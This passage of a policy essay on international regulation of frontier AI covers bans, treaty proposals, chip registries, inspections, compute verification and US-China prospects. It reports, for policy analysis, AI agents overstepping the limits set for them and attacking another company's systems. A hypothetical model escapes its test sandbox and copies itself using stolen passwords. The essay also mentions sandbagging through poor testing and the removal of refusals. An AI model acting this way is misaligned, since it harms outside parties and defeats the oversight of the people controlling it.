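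Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) make a broader case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Their scale starts with a model that has no influence on what a program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, then controls how long the program continues, and at the top it writes and runs new code. They argue that each step takes some control away from people and adds to the risks, above all to safety. They think agents that leave some control with people can provide many of the benefits, so the last step isn't worth taking. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported thousands of incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

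The main weakness of such a ban is its definition. Ordinary coding agents write and run new code all day, usually in a restricted workspace, so a ban based on that ability alone would outlaw some of the most popular AI products. Mitchell and colleagues mean agents that can do this beyond the limits people have set. But a ban on deliberately building agents without limits would not have covered the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI's agents broke the limits it had set.

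The 1980 example is also limited because the officers had time to check. A company defending its network against an attacker that acts every few seconds may have to let software respond at once. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that people can decide beforehand what the software may do and cut off its access if it goes wrong. On that view, the law would allow fast automatic defence but prohibit anyone from running a frontier agent that no human can stop.

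Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI above a certain level of capability, regardless of its safeguards. According to WLRN, their planned bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which the bill's summary defines as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that is capable enough to dominate humans. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying, in response to Amodei's essay, that people must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would avoid relying on safeguards that might fail. But today's models already outperform most people at many tasks and remain poor at others, so the bill would need to specify which abilities count. The criterion of being able to dominate humans is closer to what people fear, but no evaluator could safely test for it.

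## What could an international instrument require?

A government that bans a dangerous model gains little if a developer abroad can build the same one, because agents can attack computers anywhere on the internet. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main treaty proposals and gives two more reasons for governments to act together. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders, so governments need each other's help to check compliance. States that compete may also neglect safety. No known treaty in force deals specifically with frontier models.

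### The Council of Europe convention

The closest existing instrument is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. States began signing the convention in September 2024, and the signatories include several from outside Europe.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a Council member, so four more parties must ratify, at least three of them members.

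Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can claim to support human rights in AI without changing its laws yet. Signing does legally oblige it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies.

Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier models specifically. It has no compute or capability threshold (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. A government could meet these duties with or without special rules for frontier models. The EU has declared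 that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds nothing to what European developers already have to do.

The convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This limit on the exemption is better than the AI Act's, which refers to "testing in real world conditions", because it depends on what a test could do to outsiders. The convention would arguably cover a test whose agents might reach the internet and take personal data, but might not cover an attack that exposed only a company's source code.

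National defence lies outside the convention, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security provision a blanket exemption and notes that it applies whatever kind of body does the work. A private laboratory with an intelligence contract could therefore be exempt for that work. The exemption is not quite total, since the activities must still respect international law, but no inspector would check that they did. The parties would report to a conference of their representatives, set up their own oversight bodies and settle disputes by negotiation.

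Adding a frontier category by amendment would require every party's acceptance. A separate protocol would be easier, and the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

### The appeals and pledges of 2026

More than 30 leaders now support September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The call, as published on the Finnish President's website, asks companies for mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states, set standards and enable verification.

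Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. The IAEA sends inspectors to count nuclear material and can report a state to the UN Security Council. The Call is more modest, since its institution would only convene states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the proposal on the day of its launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

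The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed, but fewer governments support it. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the six states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Britain, Japan and the United States, which sent its treasury secretary, took part in the meeting but are not on that list. Ten companies signed, but Google, Meta and the Chinese laboratories did not.

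ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and will draw on an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. They will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared public repository. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

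The repository could be the most useful of these, because evaluators could at last compare results across companies. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué mentions no sanctions. Until governments change their laws to carry out the liability promise, a victim of a cross-border attack still has to find a court willing to hear the case.

Two larger processes are due in 2027. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November the prime minister's office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Al Jazeera reported on 23 November that Guterres had asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Neither proposal has a draft text with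 thresholds. Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva in June.

### Red lines between states

The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the red-lines campaign at the UN in September 2025. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) argued in its press release that separate national efforts can't manage a technology that crosses borders. The organisers deliberately left the exact lines to negotiators. That helped them collect signatures from people who disagree on details, but it postponed the hardest part of the work, which is agreeing on the lines.

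At a Security Council meeting in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with prohibitions that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Such an agreement would be easy to sign because it would require little that is new. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits developing these weapons by any method. The convention has no inspectors, though, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining. A ban on using AI to develop them would need some way to detect violations, or at least a duty on developers to test their models and block requests for help with such weapons.

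Others want states to prohibit AI above a certain level of capability. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that only an international prohibition would be enough, because no foreseeable technical method would let people control AI vastly smarter than themselves. Negotiators would then face the same problem as the drafters of the Sanders and Casar bill, which is that nobody can safely test whether a system has reached the prohibited level.

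If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not apply that definition, but they would not have to, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The definition only explains the purpose of those limits, which can be measured.

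### What the main treaty proposals would do

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a network already exists, and the Paris signatories plan to use its work, but it has no power to pause development.

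The earlier proposals in their review mostly set much lower thresholds than national laws do. At the chip prices assumed for Birch, a training run at each threshold would cost roughly the following amounts.

| Proposal | Threshold for regulation | Cost of a run at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | $1,400 |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 |
| Trager and others | 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million |
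| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million |

A treaty that began at 10^21 FLOP would cover many student projects. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. Bilge would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have outlawed both Alder and Birch. Low thresholds are easier to defend in a treaty than in national law, since treaties are slower to revise. But a government with thousands of companies above the threshold would have a strong reason not to sign.

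The draft on superintelligence regulates chips as well as training. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and deny AI chips to countries outside the treaty. The draft describes its numbers as guesses. A single large server can already exceed the limit, and every supercomputer does, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and weather services as well as AI companies.

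Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal also relies on restricting access to chips but leaves development legal. An International AI Agency would monitor and certify each country's own regulation of frontier models. Under a companion Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, uncertified countries could not obtain advanced chips.

Others want to agree on principles first and details later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention, a treaty that sets goals and procedures and to which governments can add specific protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) proposes one that would cover sharing the benefits of AI as well as reducing its risks, with an early protocol on global safety and security. Scholefield and colleagues describe a scheme in which models above a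 "tolerable" level of risk would belong in a joint laboratory, and nobody could build those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

| Instrument | Trigger | Main duty | Institution | Checking | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Any AI that may affect rights, democracy or the rule of law | Manage risks | Conference of the parties | National bodies and reports | Negotiation |
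| September Call | Capability thresholds, not yet set | Testing, evaluation, incident reports | Possible new UN-linked institution | To be negotiated | States meet |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training compute | Three kinds of audit | Network of safety institutes | Audits and verification between states | Pause in development |
| Superintelligence draft | Training compute and size of chip cluster | Stay below the limits | New agency with a council and inspectors | Chip monitoring, challenge inspections, satellites | Protective actions by other states |
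| Belfield's two agreements | Training compute, under national laws | Adopt adequate national regulation | International AI Agency | Certification of countries | No advanced chips |
| Framework convention with protocols | Levels of risk | Joint development above one level, a ban above another | Convention bodies and a joint laboratory | Left to protocols | Left to protocols |

Framework conventions have a mixed record. Governments agreed on the ozone convention in 1985 and added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding targets took effect only in 2005. AI is probably closer to the climate case, since limits would affect a large and fast-growing part of the economy. The Council of Europe convention is itself a framework, and only one party has ratified it in the two years since signing began. A framework with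 no first protocol attached therefore seems poorly suited to models that improve every few months.

### How could states check each other?

According to an article in Just Security, no credible mechanism exists to verify claims about models' capabilities, training runs or safety measures, which makes treaties hard to sustain. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Verification would probably have to combine several methods, because each one misses something.

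An international instrument could require AI chips to be registered, starting at the factories in Taiwan that make most of them. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, and every later owner would report selling or moving it. Inspectors would then visit sites to check a random sample of the listed chips. If a company had secretly moved 500 of its 50,000 listed chips elsewhere, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to track, because companies have already bought millions of them and some have reached buyers through smugglers.

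**Remote sensing.** Satellites can spot large new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and thermal cameras can show whether a site is running. With servers, networking and cooling, 50,000 H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

**Data-centre inspection.** Inspectors on site can read power meters and computing logs and compare them with the company's declaration. The superintelligence draft also allows challenge inspections, which a state can request if it suspects a violation. A majority of the agency's 15-member council would have to approve each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Inspections would therefore be easier to block under the draft, though none of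 the five permanent members of the Security Council would have a veto. Even under the convention's rule, no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing.

**Audits.** Auditors can read a company's internal test results, interview staff and examine its security. They can learn far more than satellite images show, but they need access and could pass secrets to a rival. Governments might accept inspectors who can read the training logs on the company's premises but can't copy them.

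A declared compute figure is easier to check than a declared capability because hardware puts a ceiling on it. An H100 can perform at most 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 50,000 of them run for 60 days, they can perform no more than

9.9 × 10^14 × 50,000 × 5.2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

A company that declared a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on these chips would be claiming that it used 3.5% of their capacity. If the power meters showed a full load for two months, inspectors would ask what else the chips had been used for. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic lets the chips perform more operations, but it would not help the company under the superintelligence draft, which counts operations in two ways and uses the higher total.

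No such ceiling exists for capability, and a developer that wants a low score can get one by testing the model poorly. A foreign inspector would need access to the model to repeat the tests, and the model is the company's most valuable secret.

Compute is easier to check than capability, but it has become less informative, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. A treaty could use chips and compute to decide where inspectors go, and then use capability tests to decide what happens next.

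The 16-chip limit would make large training runs impractical but would not stop small ones. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 operations. They would need about 30 years to train the distilled student model, so the limit would also constrain a model that falls below every national compute threshold. But 10^21 operations, which could be enough to remove a model's refusals, would take under two days. Someone could also evade the limit by linking many small clusters in different buildings. The draft prohibits this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find them first.

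### One model under a treaty

Suppose a conditional treaty is in force, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its other rules here are invented for illustration. A company plans to train a model called Dogwood on 50,000 registered H100s for 60 days.

1. *Declaration.* Two months before training, the company tells its national authority where the chips are and how much compute it plans to use. At 40% of peak speed, the total is about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The authority passes the declaration to the international agency.
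2. *First check.* Inspectors compare the site with the chip registry, sample 300 chips and install sealed power meters.
3. *Training.* The meters show a full load for 75 days instead of 60. The company explains that it lost 15 days to failed restarts, and its logs support this. Without the logs, inspectors would have to assume that Dogwood had used a quarter more compute than declared.
4. *Testing.* Three national institutes test Dogwood as an agent on an isolated cluster. In 200 attempts, it gets out of its sandbox six times, and in two of those it uses stolen passwords to start a copy of itself on another machine in the test network.
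5. *Decision.* The institutes vote for a 30-day pause, and the national authority orders the company to stop training Dogwood and using it internally.
6. *Review.* The company improves its safeguards and the institutes test again. The pause ends unless they renew it.

The testing step depends heavily on how many attempts the institutes can make. With 50 attempts instead of 200, they would have had about a 22% chance of seeing no escape (0.97^50), and Dogwood might have gone ahead.

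The company would probably argue that six escapes from a test network don't prove a danger to anyone. Scholefield and colleagues describe two answers. The researcher Luca Righetti thinks doing well on a dangerous-capability test does not by itself make a model dangerous, and would design tests that could persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to supply positive evidence that its model is safe.

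Righetti's standard fits a treaty better when a pause would hurt a powerful country's leading company, because that country will look for any weakness in the evidence. But the standard also means waiting for evidence that may come too late. A treaty could combine the two standards by letting weak evidence justify a short pause and requiring much stronger evidence to extend it. Leaving the chips idle for 30 days would cost $72 million at Birch's prices, but the company could use them for other work during the pause. It would lose more by falling behind its rivals.

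Checking that the company obeys is harder than checking the original declaration. The weights of a model like Dogwood fit on a single portable drive, so no inspector can be sure that every copy is locked away. The 50,000 chips may also be serving an older model, so inspectors would have to distinguish that use from training. Monitors on the network cables could detect pretraining because the chips exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning looks much more like serving, since the model spends most of its time generating text. Methods for distinguishing reinforcement learning from serving would need to improve before states could rely on a pause.

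Finally, the national authority has to be willing to give the order. If it refuses, the agency can accuse the state of a breach, and the other members can restrict its supply of chips. That threat could work against a country that imports chips, but it would have little force against the United States, whose companies design most of them.

### Would the United States and China agree?

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A day later, his adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). These statements rule out an international AI agency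 modelled on the IAEA under the current US administration.

They don't clearly rule out an agreement between two governments. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day after Kratsios spoke. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee Jae-min (2026) considers comprehensive regulation out of reach for now but is encouraged by one result of that summit, a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. If agents escaped from an American test and attacked a Chinese power company, a call could stop Beijing from treating the accident as an act of war. But someone would first have to identify whose agents they were, which took days in the Hugging Face case.

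The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles offer a precedent for going further without a new organisation. The two governments verified compliance by inspecting each other and using their own satellites. A similar AI agreement between the United States and China would avoid much of the objection to global regulators and cover most of the hardware. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

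China sounds more favourable to international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Neither statement commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. China has also not signed the September Call, the Paris Call or the Council of Europe convention.

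The United States and China have unequal computing capacity, which would make any agreement difficult. A treaty that froze the number of chips each country could own would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to accept it. A cap on the largest training run would constrain the United States more, because only its companies have enough chips to go far above the cap. Each side would therefore prefer a different limit, even if it trusted the other.

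Support from other countries can't be taken for granted either. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why governments in developing countries see the risks of AI differently from the few countries that lead its development. A treaty that only restricts AI gives a country without frontier developers little in return for signing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same problem, so its drafters promised members help with peaceful nuclear technology. The September Call begins to address this with a request for access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in all regions.

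### Military models and open weights

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally apply to civilian and military models from both companies and governments, according to its summary in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. If the treaty excluded military models, a government could move a risky training run to an air force base and declare it exempt, even though the run would use the same chips and methods and carry the same danger of losing control.

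Governments are unlikely to let foreigners test a military model. They might accept a weaker rule under which the chips count towards the registry, the state declares the size of each training run, and its own institute does the capability tests. Nuclear safeguards similarly let a state withdraw material from inspection to fuel submarines if it first makes arrangements with the IAEA. This leaves a gap in inspections, but other states know about it.

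Once a developer publishes the weights of an open-weight model, a pause has no effect on the copies, and a country can't be in breach for failing to recall them. The decision has to come before publication, so a treaty would need to make testing with the safeguards removed a condition of publishing a covered model's weights. This would affect China more than other leading states, because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. It would also annoy smaller countries that rely on these models because no foreign company or government can switch them off.

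To control later changes, the superintelligence draft classifies any further training of an existing model as post-training, which has separate limits. As the two-day example showed, small changes would still go undetected. A treaty could probably stop people from building a much stronger model out of an open one, but not from removing the open model's safeguards.

### An agreement without the leading states

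Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty can be effective only if the United States and China join. All other countries together have about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, so an inspection system limited to those countries would miss nearly all frontier training.

The other countries have more influence as customers. The PYMNTS article summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. They could also share test facilities and a system for tracking incidents. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could similarly make market access for AI agents conditional on compliance with certain standards. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole countries, with members refusing imports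 that depend on AI from uncertified countries.

Market access would give such a coalition leverage. If the coalition accounted for a quarter of the revenue of Alder's owner, $10 billion a year would depend on compliance. The EU already uses this power alone, and a coalition would make it harder for a company to skip one market. A company might still withhold its best models from the coalition if customers elsewhere paid enough. Members whose businesses then fell behind would be tempted to leave.

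The leverage also applies only to products. OpenAI's research model was never for sale, so no importing country could have refused it. A coalition could make market access depend on how a company runs its internal tests, but it would then need evaluators inside laboratories in California or Beijing. Companies might agree, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised in Paris to admit independent experts, but their governments could object. The US government could, for example, treat the results of security tests as too sensitive to share.

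Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that countries need a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for something similar. Shared incident reports would be useful even if only some countries joined, because the victim's country could report an attack even if the developer's country were not a member. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and could have reported it to other members days before OpenAI identified its own agents.

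Some critics think the search for a treaty is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch told a news agency that an agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on undisturbed (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing law, including laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to the same warnings by calling instead for urgent international legal efforts.

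Spielkamp is right about the pace, as the Council of Europe's experience confirms. But hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agents to attack, and the AI Act's research exemption may cover the tests in which the agents attacked. Domestic enforcement and international negotiation also compete for little besides officials' time. A government that has inspected its own data centres and tested its own developers' models would have far more to offer when it asks another government to do the same.
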